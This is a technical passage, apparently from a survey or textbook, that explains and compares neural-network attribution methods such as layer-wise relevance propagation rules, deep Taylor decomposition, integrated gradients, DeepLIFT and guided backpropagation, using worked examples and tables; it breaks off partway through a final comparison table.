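In the running example, the z+ rule assigns the output's whole relevance of 1 to unit 1, and then all of it to x1, so the map is (1, 0). x2 receives no relevance, although setting it to zero would raise the output from 1 to 6. In deep networks, z+ maps are much smoother than LRP-0 maps because they have no negative values to cancel positive ones. In classifiers, z+ maps tend to change little when a different class is explained.

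The z+ rule also depends on the sign of the output. When unit 2's weight to y was changed from −1 to −100, the output was −296. The z+ rule assigns all of this to unit 1, the only positive contributor, and the map becomes (−296, 0). Unit 1 gets all the negative relevance even though it raised the output and unit 2 lowered it.

LRP-γ lies between LRP-0 and the z+ rule. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) gives it as LRP-0 with each contribution replaced by

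z_ij = a_i · (w_ij + γ·w_ij⁺),

where w_ij⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 0 this is LRP-0, and as γ grows it approaches the z+ rule. For an active ReLU unit, the extra term also makes the denominator larger, so no ratio can explode.

According to *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, a larger γ, especially in the lower layers, makes explanations more robust and brings them closer to Shapley values. A Shapley value is the average change in the output when a feature is added, taken over all orders of adding the features. In the running example, if zero stands for an absent feature, the output is 0 with neither input, 6 with x1 alone, 1 with x2 alone and 1 with both, so the Shapley values are (3, −2). Increasing γ brings LRP-γ closer to these values only up to a point. The result is (3.17, −2.17) for γ = 0.25 but (1.73, −0.73) for γ = 1, and it approaches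 (1, 0) as γ grows further.

| Rule, used in both layers | Relevance of units 1, 2 and 3 | Map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4, −3, 0 | (6, −5) | 1 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.1 | 3.64, −2.73, 0 | (4.85, −4.19) | 0.67 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 2.5, −1.5, 0 | (3.17, −2.17) | 1 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 2, −1, 0 | (2.67, −2.67) | 0 |
| z+ rule | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |

All five maps explain the same output of the same network. Three of them conserve relevance exactly but differ on whether x2 matters.

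### Composites

Early applications used one rule throughout a network, but later ones usually combine several rules, an approach called a composite. Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set out how to choose a rule for each layer, with LRP-0 near the output, LRP-ε in the middle and LRP-γ in the lower layers. In the upper layers, this preserves the signed evidence that separates one class from another. The lower layers use a smoother rule because LRP-0 would produce noise there.

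In the running example, applying LRP-0 from the output to the hidden units gives hidden relevances of 4 and −3. The z+ rule then assigns all of unit 1's relevance to x1 and splits unit 2's into −2 for x1 and −1 for x2, so the map is (2, −1). Unlike the pure z+ map, it shows that x2 counts against the output, because LRP-0 preserved the negative relevance of unit 2.

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, describe the composite that had become common in image classification:

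- LRP-ε with a small ε, or LRP-0, in the fully connected layers near the output
- LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers, usually with α = 1 or α = 2
- in many cases, a flat rule in the layer next to the input

The flat rule divides a unit's relevance equally among its inputs, whatever their values and weights. LRP-0, the z+ rule and LRP-γ all give zero relevance to an input of zero, so they share the problem of the black ball on a white background. The flat rule avoids this problem and makes the last step insensitive to shifts in how pixel values are coded, but it discards all information about which pixels in the neighbourhood mattered. This loss is small in a convolution, whose filters cover only a few pixels, but total in a fully connected layer. In the first layer of the running example, the flat rule gives x1 and x2 a relevance of 0.5 each.

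Kohlbrenner and colleagues used boxes drawn around objects to measure the benefit of composites. For each map, they divided the positive relevance inside the object's box by the positive relevance in the whole image. They also computed a weighted score, multiplying this share by the ratio of image area to box area so that small objects count for more. Relevance spread evenly over the image gives a weighted score of 1. The table lists results for CaffeNet on about 15,000 image-class pairs from Pascal VOC, a dataset whose images can contain several kinds of object, and for the deeper VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet images.

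| Method | Weighted score, Pascal VOC | Weighted score, ImageNet | Share inside box, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at input | 2.716 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.664 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
| z+ rule throughout | 1.486 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.128 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Even spread | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

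The z+ rule does badly on Pascal VOC, where it tends to mark every object in the picture. LRP-0 does badly on VGG-16, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute to the network's greater depth. The composites avoid both weaknesses, most clearly when the object is small. Kohlbrenner and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they claim that composites consistently outperform other methods, since the α = 1 composite has a lower unweighted share on ImageNet than guided backpropagation or the uniform z+ rule.

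The test also assumes that the networks base their decisions mainly on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering the object or the background with the average colour, and the class score fell more when they covered the object. The object is therefore more important than the background, but the background can matter too. If a network uses water to recognise a boat, a map that correctly marks the water as relevant would score lower on the test. The test score also ignores negative relevance, so it cannot support their further claim that composites place negative relevance precisely.

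Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, agree that this type of composite responds to the class, but trace the effect to the structure of convolutional networks. The z+ rule produces a fixed pattern in the convolutional layers, and LRP-0 in the layers above only scales it. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the choice of class can strengthen or weaken the pattern in each cell of an 8-by-8 grid, but the detail within a cell stays the same. Guided Grad-CAM similarly combines fine detail with coarse, class-dependent weights, but the composite needs only one backward pass and can give a cell negative relevance.

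Composites have since become part of standard software and applied work. Zennit includes one called EpsilonPlusFlat, after its three rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used LRP-ε with ε = 1 in the classification layer and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers to explain classifiers of tissue images. For convolutional networks applied to text, however, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that LRP-ε with a small ε works well on its own. Most of these choices are based on experience with particular networks, so a new architecture may need a new combination.

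### Deep Taylor decomposition

Deep Taylor decomposition was an attempt to derive the rules from a mathematical principle. It builds on the first-order Taylor expansion, the linear approximation behind the gradient map. If one expands the network's output f around a root point x̃, where f(x̃) = 0, the output becomes a sum with one term per input,

f(x) ≈ Σ_i ∂f/∂x_i(x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i),

and each term can serve as that input's relevance. Bach and colleagues had already considered this for whole networks and found it difficult to choose the root. A nearby root may look identical to the original image, in which case the difference x − x̃ explains nothing to a person. Moving in a straight line towards an image of another class leads through points that do not resemble natural images.

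*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) replaces the one expansion of the network by many small ones, one for each unit. Take a unit whose relevance equals its value, ReLU(w·x + b), and assume that it is active. A root is any point where w·x̃ + b = 0. To find one, start at the input x and move in a direction v until the sum reaches zero. The difference x − x̃ is then (w·x + b)/(w·v) times v, and the expansion gives input i the share

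w_i·v_i / (w·v)

of the unit's relevance. The rule depends entirely on the direction v.

For unit 1 of the running example, w = (1, −1) and x = (2, 1), so its value is 1 and every point with x1 = x2 is a root. Different directions lead to different points on this line:

| Direction v | Root point | Relevance of x1 and x2 | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the input itself | (0, 0) | 2, −1 | LRP-0 |
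| (2, 0), only inputs with positive weights | (1, 1) | 1, 0 | z+ rule |
| (1, −1), the weights | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5, 0.5 | w² rule |

The z+ rule finds a root by reducing only the inputs that increase the unit's output, until that output reaches zero. The inputs that decrease the output stay unchanged, so they receive no relevance. If the inputs are non-negative and the bias is not positive, the root is also non-negative, so the rule suits layers that take their inputs from ReLUs. The w² rule uses the nearest root and distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights. It suits inputs that can have any sign.

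In a deep network, a hidden unit's relevance depends on everything above it, not just on its value. The derivation assumes that this relevance is the unit's value times a positive constant, R_j = c_j·a_j. The constant rescales the unit's weights and cancels out of the share w_i·v_i/(w·v), so the same rules apply at every layer and don't require computing a root.

The running example shows how rough this assumption can be. With the z+ rule at the output, unit 1 receives the entire output, so c_1 = y/h1. This is 1 at (2, 1), but at (1.8, 1), with the same units active, h1 is 0.8 and y is 0.4, so c_1 is 0.5. It reaches zero when x1 is 5/3, well before the supposed root at (1, 1). The error is harmless here because any root that differs from the input only in x1 gives all the relevance to x1, but in general the derived rule need not match the expansion that justifies it.

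### Sixt and Landgraf's critique

Sixt and Landgraf checked the mathematics of the derivation. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only within one linear region. They proved that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge this region, so each root must lie in the same linear region as the input. The standard rules do not ensure this.

They then consider what follows if all the roots do satisfy the condition. There are two cases, and neither supports the usual rules.

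In the first case, the roots stay constant when the input changes slightly. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the layer-by-layer procedure then reduces to the gradient multiplied by x − x̃, plus any relevance left at the root. With roots at zero and no remainder, this is gradient × input. The layered expansion gains nothing in that case, although it was introduced partly to obtain something more stable than the gradient.

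In the second case, the roots move with the input, as they do under the z+ rule, where unit 1's root for an active input (x1, x2) is (x2, x2). The derivative of the root with respect to the input then enters the relevance of the layers below. The theory places almost no restriction on that derivative, so a suitable choice of roots could justify any map. The rules in use are less arbitrary because each fixes its direction in advance, but the theory gives no reason to prefer one rule over another. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, which are the only attribution that satisfies a certain set of four axioms.

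Smooth activation functions would remove the borders between regions, but each layer's expansion would then include derivatives of the layer above it, so a network with n layers would involve derivatives of order n. The original derivation proposed restricting biases to zero or below to make the origin a valid root, but this does not help either. If every bias is −1, the output and the gradient are both zero at the origin, so the expansion there gives no explanation of the output.

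To check whether the roots leave their regions in practice, Sixt and Landgraf computed them for 1,000 random inputs to a network with three layers of ten units each, random weights and non-positive biases. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, only 38.7 per cent of the roots had the same gradient as the input, although the theory requires all of them to. The other rules they tested also fell short of 100 per cent. Violations may be more frequent than these figures suggest, because two separate regions can share a gradient. For LRP-γ, 13.85 per cent of the roots also gave exactly the same network output as the input, so the step from one to the other could not account for the output.

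The network was untrained, so the percentages do not carry over to trained classifiers, but Sixt and Landgraf rightly argue that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general guarantee. Their critique removes one argument for trusting LRP maps, though it does not show that the maps are wrong. Reviews had cited the theoretical foundation as a reason to call LRP trustworthy. Without it, the choice of rule rests on tests and users' judgement. Sixt and Landgraf quote Montavon, Binder and colleagues as advising practitioners to inspect the network's layers and ask people which kind of explanation they find most understandable. That is sensible advice for making a readable picture, but not necessarily a faithful one.

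### Relevance as a flow with least entropy

Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, derive the rules without a Taylor expansion. They treat the network as a graph in which relevance flows backward along the connections. Conservation requires that all relevance entering a unit from above leave it below. They treat biases as extra input nodes with a fixed value of 1, so the relevance a bias absorbs is still counted.

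The forward pass supplies a reference for how the flow should divide at each unit. For the z+ rule, this reference is each input's share of the unit's positive contributions. These shares are non-negative and sum to 1, so they can serve as probabilities for a particle that starts at the output and steps backward at random. In the running example, the particle goes from the output to unit 1 and then to x1, each with probability 1. From unit 2, it would go to x1 with probability 2/3 and to x2 with probability 1/3, but it never reaches unit 2.

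Of the flows that satisfy the constraint, Gibaru and Nyiri select the one that divides most like the reference. They measure the difference by relative entropy, which for two probability distributions p and q is Σ p·ln(p/q) and is zero only if the two are identical. They show that the z+ rule is the unique flow with zero relative entropy to its reference. Finding the flow closest to a reference process under constraints is known as entropic optimal transport. LRP-αβ and LRP-0 each follow from a different reference, which for LRP-0 is the signed contributions themselves. Signed contributions such as 4 and −3 are not probabilities, so this case needs an extended definition of entropy, and the picture of a wandering particle no longer applies.

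The result places the rules in one precise framework but does not determine which to use. Because the minimum is zero, the best flow copies the reference at every unit, so choosing a reference is the same as choosing a rule, just as choosing a root was in deep Taylor decomposition. The new derivation has the advantage of not requiring any point to lie in a particular linear region. It also covers networks that are not arranged in strict layers and networks whose output can jump, such as those that route each input to one of several specialised subnetworks.

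Gibaru and Nyiri also state that when the input crosses an isolated kink, a border between linear regions where a ReLU switches on or off, the LRP-0 map jumps and the z+ map stays continuous. On VGG-16, random changes to the input with a standard deviation of 0.00001 altered the LRP-0 map by 1.5 per cent and the maps of the other rules by 0.06 to 0.11 per cent. The z+ map can still jump if the kink is not isolated. In the running example, units 1 and 3 switch at the same moment, and the z+ map jumps from (−1.92, 0) at (1.01, 0.99) to (0, −1.96) at (0.99, 1.01).

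The framework also produces new rules. One of them sets α for each unit to the unit's value divided by the largest value in its layer, and β to 1 − α. More active units thus send more of their relevance to the inputs that excite them. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image network whose hidden values can be negative, Gibaru and Nyiri found that the z+ rule lost part of the output, while the new rule conserved it. The new rule also scored highest of those tested on a faithfulness measure that removes pixels in order of relevance.

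Because β is never negative, this rule can assign positive relevance to an input that lowers the output. In the running example, the largest hidden value is 3, so unit 1 has α = 1/3 and β = 2/3. If all of the output's relevance of 1 goes to unit 1, then x1 receives 1/3 and x2 receives 2/3. Yet x2 lowers the output through both active units, by inhibiting unit 1 and by exciting unit 2. Positive relevance under this rule therefore shows only that an input was involved, whereas Bach and colleagues had meant it as evidence for the class.

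Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *A Game Theoretic Attribution Framework*, derive the same family of rules by treating backward attribution as a game between two players who move through an extended version of the network's graph. Ordinary gradients and all the LRP-αβ rules correspond to different equilibria of this game. Because Taylor roots, reference flows and game equilibria all lead to the same formulas, a derivation alone is weak evidence that a given rule describes the network correctly.

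## Relevance and guided gradients written as modified gradients, 2016–2018

LRP-0 and gradient × input both gave the map (6, −5) in the running example. Two 2016 papers, *Not Just a Black Box* and *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues), proved that the two methods are equal in any network built from weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling. The proof also suggests a way to write other attribution rules as the ordinary chain rule with one part replaced, which makes them easier to compare.

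### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × input

The proof writes the relevance of each unit as its value times a coefficient, R_j = a_j·c_j. At the output, the relevance is y itself, so the coefficient is 1, which is also the derivative of y with respect to itself. Now suppose that in some layer every c_j is the derivative of y with respect to a_j. LRP-0 then gives unit i in the layer below

R_i = Σ_j (a_i·w_ij / z_j) · a_j·c_j = a_i · Σ_j w_ij · (a_j / z_j) · c_j.

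This again has the form a_i·c_i, with c_i = Σ_j w_ij·(a_j/z_j)·c_j. The ratio a_j/z_j is 1 for an active ReLU unit, because a_j = z_j, and 0 for an inactive one. These values are the derivatives of the ReLU, so the formula for c_i is the chain rule, and c_i is the derivative of y with respect to a_i. Repeating the step down to the input gives R_i = x_i·∂y/∂x_i.

In the running example, the hidden relevances 4, −3 and 0 are the hidden values 1, 3 and 0 multiplied by the upstream signals 4, −1 and 2.

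The equivalence requires the stabiliser ε to be zero and the denominators to include the biases, which Kindermans and colleagues treat as weights from an extra input that always equals 1. If the network ends in a sigmoid or softmax, the relevance must start at the logit before it. Each linear piece of the activation function must also lie on a line through the origin, because the ratio a/z equals the slope only in that case. This is true of the ReLU but not of a ReLU capped at 6, which at z = 12 has a ratio of 0.5 and a slope of 0. *Not Just a Black Box* is therefore slightly too broad in claiming the result for all piecewise linear activations.

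One can therefore compute an LRP-0 map from an ordinary gradient, without unstable divisions. LRP differs from this gradient computation only with other rules or other activation functions.

Kindermans and colleagues add that an exact division of the network's function can still mislead about the data. Suppose that x1 records a signal plus a disturbance, and x2 records only the disturbance. Unit 1 computes x1 − x2, which recovers the signal. At (2, 1), the signal and the disturbance are both 1, and LRP-0 divides the unit's value of 1 into 2 for x1 and −1 for x2. This correctly describes how the unit uses x2, although x2 contains no signal. In terms of deep Taylor decomposition, the root search in LRP-0 runs along the whole input vector, which amounts to treating the whole input as signal. A search along (1, 0), the direction in which only the signal changes, would give the unit's whole value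 to x1.

A preliminary test on a network with a single hidden layer compared LRP-0 and plain gradient maps by eye as increasing amounts of noise were added to images of handwritten digits. The LRP-0 map was crisp without noise, partly because the background pixels were zero, but it deteriorated as the noise grew. The plain gradient map stayed fairly stable.

### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

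LRP-0 also has the saturation problem, so it assigns x zero relevance in the earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. Two methods from 2017 avoid this by comparing the input x with a baseline x̄ that represents the absence of information. For photographs, the baseline is often a black image.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Their method, integrated gradients, gives feature i the score

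(x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt.

With a baseline of 0, the saturated function has a slope of 1 on the first half of the path to x = 2 and a slope of 0 on the second half. The average slope is 1/2, so x receives 2·1/2 = 1, the full change in the output. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores always sum to f(x) − f(x̄). The method takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per map.

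DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, first run the network on the baseline and store the value of every unit. The backward pass then uses the weights as usual, but at each activation function the method's Rescale rule replaces the derivative with a difference quotient,

(f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄),

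where z̄ is the unit's sum at the baseline. In the saturated function, the ReLU receives −1 at the input and 1 at the baseline, and it outputs 0 and 1. The quotient is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 1/2, and x again receives 1.

The quotient also removes a jump that biases cause in gradient × input. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10. As x passes 10, gradient × input's score for x jumps from 0 to 10 and its score for the bias jumps from 0 to −10, although the output is still close to zero. DeepLIFT with a baseline of 0 gives x a score of x − 10 above that point, which grows continuously from zero.

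In the running example with a zero baseline, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT again give (6, −5), since the gradient is the same at every point between the origin and the input. Another baseline can change even the signs of the attributions. At the baseline (0, 2), the output is 2, so the attributions must sum to 1 − 2 = −1. Both methods give (−2, 1), which means that x1 counts against the output relative to this baseline.

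The two methods agree for every baseline in a network with one hidden layer. Each sum z changes at a constant rate along the straight path, so averaging the ReLU's derivative over the path gives the difference quotient. In deeper networks, the sums no longer change at a constant rate, so the methods can differ.

They can also differ on whether two networks that compute the same function get the same map. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance. The following formulas have equal outputs for every input:

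- F = ReLU(x1 − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- G = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At (3, 1), both equal 1. With a zero baseline where the method uses one, the maps are:

| Method | Map for F | Map for G |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP-0, biases in the denominators | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP-0, biases left out of the denominators | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

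Sundararajan and colleagues attribute DeepLIFT's failure to the chain rule not holding for finite differences. The rule does hold along a single chain of units, because the intermediate difference cancels: (Δf/Δh)·(Δh/Δg) = Δf/Δg. The problem arises when a unit combines several inputs. In F, the outer ReLU's quotient of 1/2 reduces the scores of both inputs. In G, the threshold acts on x1 before x2 is combined with it, so only x1's score shrinks.

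They also state that LRP breaks implementation invariance but, like DeepLIFT, handles saturation. Both statements are false for LRP-0 in a ReLU network with biases in the denominators, because it then equals gradient × input, which is invariant and fails under saturation. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the invariance claim without this exception. The claim is true for LRP-0 without the biases, as the table shows, and for the z+ rule. For example, if a network with non-negative inputs computes x1 as ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2), the z+ rule gives x2 a share of the credit.

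Sundararajan and colleagues prefer integrated gradients partly because it is the only single-path method that satisfies a particular list of axioms, including equal treatment of features with interchangeable roles. The axioms don't specify a baseline, and they also allow methods that average over several paths, such as Shapley values. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, while Shapley values give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also credits only the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues regard this as misleading and added a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately.

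### The chain rule with a replaceable factor

Kindermans and colleagues had proved a result for one rule and one kind of activation function. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to a family. They write the gradient as a sum over the paths from input i to output c, with the activation derivatives as explicit factors beside the weights. They then replace each derivative f′(z) with some other function g(z):

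∂^g y_c/∂x_i = Σ_paths (Π w) · (Π g(z)).

With g = f′, this is the ordinary partial derivative. Three propositions connect the formula to attribution methods:

1. LRP-ε equals the input times the modified derivative with g(z) = f(z)/z.
2. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule equals x − x̄ times the modified derivative with g(z) = (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄).
3. LRP-ε equals gradient × input if all activation functions are ReLUs. It equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every activation function satisfies f(0) = 0.

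Proposition 1 follows almost directly from the derivation above, where the ratio a_j/z_j is already f(z_j)/z_j. The derivation used the ReLU only in its last step, to equate the ratio with a derivative. For Proposition 2, DeepLIFT's multipliers are the weights in linear layers and the difference quotients at activation functions.

Ancona and colleagues assume that ε is small enough to neglect, but one can include it exactly by using f(z)/(z + ε·sign(z)). With ε = 1, this factor is 1/2 for unit 1 of the running example and 3/4 for unit 2. A further 1/2 comes from the stabiliser at the output. The modified derivatives are then

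- for x1: (1/2)·(4·1/2 − 1·3/4) = 0.625
- for x2: (1/2)·(−4·1/2 − 1·3/4) = −1.375.

Multiplying by the input (2, 1) gives (1.25, −1.375), the LRP-ε map found earlier. So in a ReLU network, LRP-ε is gradient × input with the backpropagated signal weakened at each active unit.

The formula also shortens the software. Deep learning libraries compute the chain rule automatically and let a programmer override the derivative of an operation. For LRP-ε, the override at each activation function takes one line:

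```
def activation_backward(upstream, z, a):
    return upstream * a / (z + eps * sign(z))
```

An ordinary gradient call then computes the modified gradient, and multiplying it by the input gives the map. The override acts only at activation functions, so it omits the stabiliser at a linear output. This omission rescales the whole map without changing its pattern. Ancona and colleagues' published TensorFlow version adds ε without giving it the sign of z. This makes almost no difference for a ReLU, whose output is zero when z is negative, but with tanh the denominator comes close to zero when z is near −ε. DeepLIFT requires a similar override and a second forward pass to obtain the values at the baseline.

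### Where the ratio and the derivative differ

For a ReLU, f(z)/z and f′(z) are the same function. For tanh they are not:

| Activation | z | f(z) | f(z)/z | f′(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 2 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.5025 | 50.25 | 0.25 |
| sigmoid | −0.01 | 0.4975 | −49.75 | 0.25 |

At z = 2, tanh is nearly flat, so gradient × input passes very little through the unit. LRP-0 passes about seven times as much because it replaces the derivative with tanh(z)/z. Since tanh(0) = 0, this ratio is the average slope of tanh between 0 and z, and LRP-0 therefore behaves like DeepLIFT with a zero baseline when there are no biases. In a tanh network, unlike in a ReLU network, LRP thus reduces the effect of saturation on the attributions.

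LRP's factor can't be interpreted as an average slope for the sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 when its input is 0. LRP attributes the 0.5 to the unit's inputs, however small they are, so the factor grows without limit as z approaches zero. The factor also changes sign at zero, so moving z from −0.01 to 0.01 turns strong evidence against a class into strong evidence for it. DeepLIFT with z̄ = 0 subtracts the 0.5, which gives a factor of about 0.25 near zero.

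Ancona and colleagues trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits with four activation functions. LRP-ε gave reasonable maps with ReLU and tanh, but with the sigmoid and softplus it failed, concentrating the attribution on a few pixels. Softplus, ln(1 + e^z), is a smooth approximation of the ReLU that equals 0.69 at zero. They suspected that large ratios f(z)/z caused the failures but did not test this directly. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) also cites f(0) ≠ 0 as a limitation of LRP.

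The activation function GELU satisfies the condition. It equals z·Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the ratio is Φ(z), which lies between 0 and 1. At z = −1, the ratio is 0.16 but the derivative is −0.08, so LRP-0 and gradient × input pass on signals of opposite sign. Methods for transformers use the same kind of substitution for other operations.

Biases make LRP and DeepLIFT give different attributions even when f(0) = 0. For the formula F above, LRP-0 gives (3, −1) and DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5). LRP-0 assigns −1 to the bias, while DeepLIFT cancels the bias by subtracting the baseline.

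The path formula also assumes that a network combines its signals only by weighted sums and pooling. LSTM recurrent networks also multiply signals in gates, where one value controls how much of another gets through. Ancona and colleagues give the example h = ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2), which is 1 at (2, 1) and 0 at the zero baseline. Using the ordinary derivative for the product, DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 1. These scores sum to 2 because the method counts the joint effect of the two factors twice. Integrated gradients gives (0.75, 0.25), which sums to 1.

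Difference quotients can avoid this failure. The first version of DeepLIFT, in *Not Just a Black Box*, had a rule for products that divides the joint effect equally and would give (0.5, 0.5) in this example. Such a rule changes the backward pass at the multiplication, though, so overriding the activation functions is not enough to implement it. Ancona and colleagues found in feature-removal tests that DeepLIFT closely approximated integrated gradients on most networks but not on an LSTM.

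### Guided backpropagation and the z+ rule

Ancona and colleagues left out the deconvnet and guided backpropagation because these methods work only with ReLUs, and they wanted to compare methods across architectures. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, give a formula that covers both. If z is a ReLU's input and u is the upstream signal, the signal sent down is

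H(u) · G′(z).

(Nie and colleagues write h and g in lower case, but their g is not the factor of Ancona and colleagues.) The methods use the following functions:

- Gradient map: H(u) = u and G(z) = ReLU(z)
- Deconvnet: H(u) = ReLU(u) and G(z) = z
- Guided backpropagation: H(u) = ReLU(u) and G(z) = ReLU(z)

G′(z) fits the framework of Ancona and colleagues because the forward pass alone determines it. H(u) does not, because the upstream signal depends on which output is being explained and on all the changes the backward pass has already made to the signal in higher layers.

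Guided backpropagation can still be made to fit the path formula if one runs it first and records which units pass their signal back. In the running example, the factors of the three units would be 1, 0 and 0 for y, and 0, 1 and 0 for −y. The ordinary gradient has factors of 1, 1 and 0 in both cases. So guided backpropagation is a modified gradient for each output separately, but no single function g(z) describes it for a given input.

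The z+ rule fits better, provided that a second part of the chain rule may change as well. If the values a_i are non-negative, a contribution a_i·w_ij is positive exactly when its weight is positive. Writing R_j = a_j·c_j as before gives

c_i = Σ_j w_ij⁺ · (a_j / z_j⁺) · c_j.

The rule therefore replaces each weight with its positive part, w_ij⁺, and each derivative with a_j/z_j⁺. In the running example, the output has a value of 1 and positive contributions that sum to 4, so its factor is 1/4. The coefficient of unit 1 is 4·1/4 = 1. Unit 1 has a value of 1 and a positive contribution of 2 from x1, so its factor is 1/2. The coefficient of x1 is 1·1/2·1 = 1/2, and multiplying by x1 = 2 gives a relevance of 1. The weight from x2 to unit 1 becomes zero, so the relevance map is (1, 0). When inputs can be negative, as in photographs with the average colour subtracted, a contribution may not have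 the same sign as its weight, so the first layer needs a different rule.

Guided backpropagation and the z+ rule both favour positive signals, but guided backpropagation discards negative sums, while the z+ rule removes negative weights before adding. In the earlier example, signals of 5 and 6 came back through weights of 1 and −1, and guided backpropagation discarded both because they summed to −1. The z+ rule would pass on the 5, scaled by the factor of the unit above. It therefore restricts the map to paths made entirely of positive weights, whereas guided backpropagation can include paths with negative weights.

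The methods also differ in how much of the backward pass depends on the chosen output. Under the z+ rule, explaining another class uses different last-layer weights and changes the coefficients computed from them, but the forward pass fixes all the factors and weights in lower layers. Guided backpropagation applies its test again at every ReLU, so a different class can, in principle, change which signals pass through any layer.

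LRP-γ has a similar form, and LRP-αβ combines two terms of this kind, one with the positive weights and one with the negative.

### Taylor terms and monotone parts

*A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2020) unifies attribution methods by what they distribute among the features instead of by their backward passes. It approximates the change in output between a baseline and the input by a polynomial in the changes of the features. Some terms involve one feature, and others involve several. Each method is a rule for assigning these terms to features. Gradient × input assigns the first-order terms and omits the rest. Integrated gradients divides a joint term in proportion to the exponents, so a term in x1²·x2 goes two thirds to x1 and one third to x2. Seven methods fit this scheme, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation do not, because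 neither divides a difference between two outputs.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, by Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), extends the scheme to fourteen methods and corrects the classification of LRP-ε. The 2020 version grouped LRP-ε with DeepLIFT as a method that distributes higher-order terms, but the 2021 version states that LRP-ε distributes only first-order terms in ReLU networks. The 2021 version also proves that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule matches integrated gradients within each layer. The scheme reveals a questionable assignment in the z+ rule, which gives the terms of opposing inputs to the supporting inputs, in addition to their own. In unit 1 of the running example, x1 receives the −1 that x2 contributes.

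The scheme suits ReLU networks poorly because a piecewise linear function has no higher-order terms within a linear region. Deng and colleagues propose softplus networks as a smooth substitute, but LRP-ε fails on standard softplus. Their second-order formula for integrated gradients was also inaccurate on a convolutional sigmoid network, differing from the actual maps by 40 per cent on average. They attribute this error to the polynomial, which missed 42 per cent of the change in output.

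Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite the network itself as a difference between two networks whose weights are all non-negative. They use the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b, which lets the second network carry everything that the original subtracts. For non-negative inputs, the running example becomes

y = 6·max(x1, x2) − (3x1 + 5x2).

Both parts are monotone, meaning that neither falls when an input rises. At (2, 1), their gradients are (6, 0) and (3, 5), and the difference is the usual gradient, (3, −5). Unlike the z+ rule, the split keeps the opposing evidence, in a separate part. In deep networks, the two parts grow enormous because nothing within them cancels, so Zimmermann and Loho subtract an adjustable amount from the parts' gradients at each layer. The result ranges from the gradient of a split part to a multiple of the original gradient, and they mostly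 work in between. On VGG-16, their best variant scored 0.651 on a measure of how well maps locate objects, against 0.632 for guided backpropagation and 0.615 for LRP-γ. Different variants did best on different measures.

### The rules side by side

The table below writes each method as a change to the chain rule. Here a = f(z) is a unit's output, w⁺ is the positive part of a weight, z⁺ is the sum of a unit's positive contributions, and z_γ is the unit's sum under LRP-γ. The entries for the z+ rule and LRP-γ assume that each layer's inputs are non-negative.

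| Method | In place of f′(z) | Weights | Negative upstream signals | Final multiplier | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | f′(z) | w | kept | none | no |
| Gradient × input | f′(z) | w | kept | x | in ReLU networks without biases |
| Integrated gradients | f′(z), with the whole gradient averaged from x̄ to x | w | kept | x − x̄ | yes |
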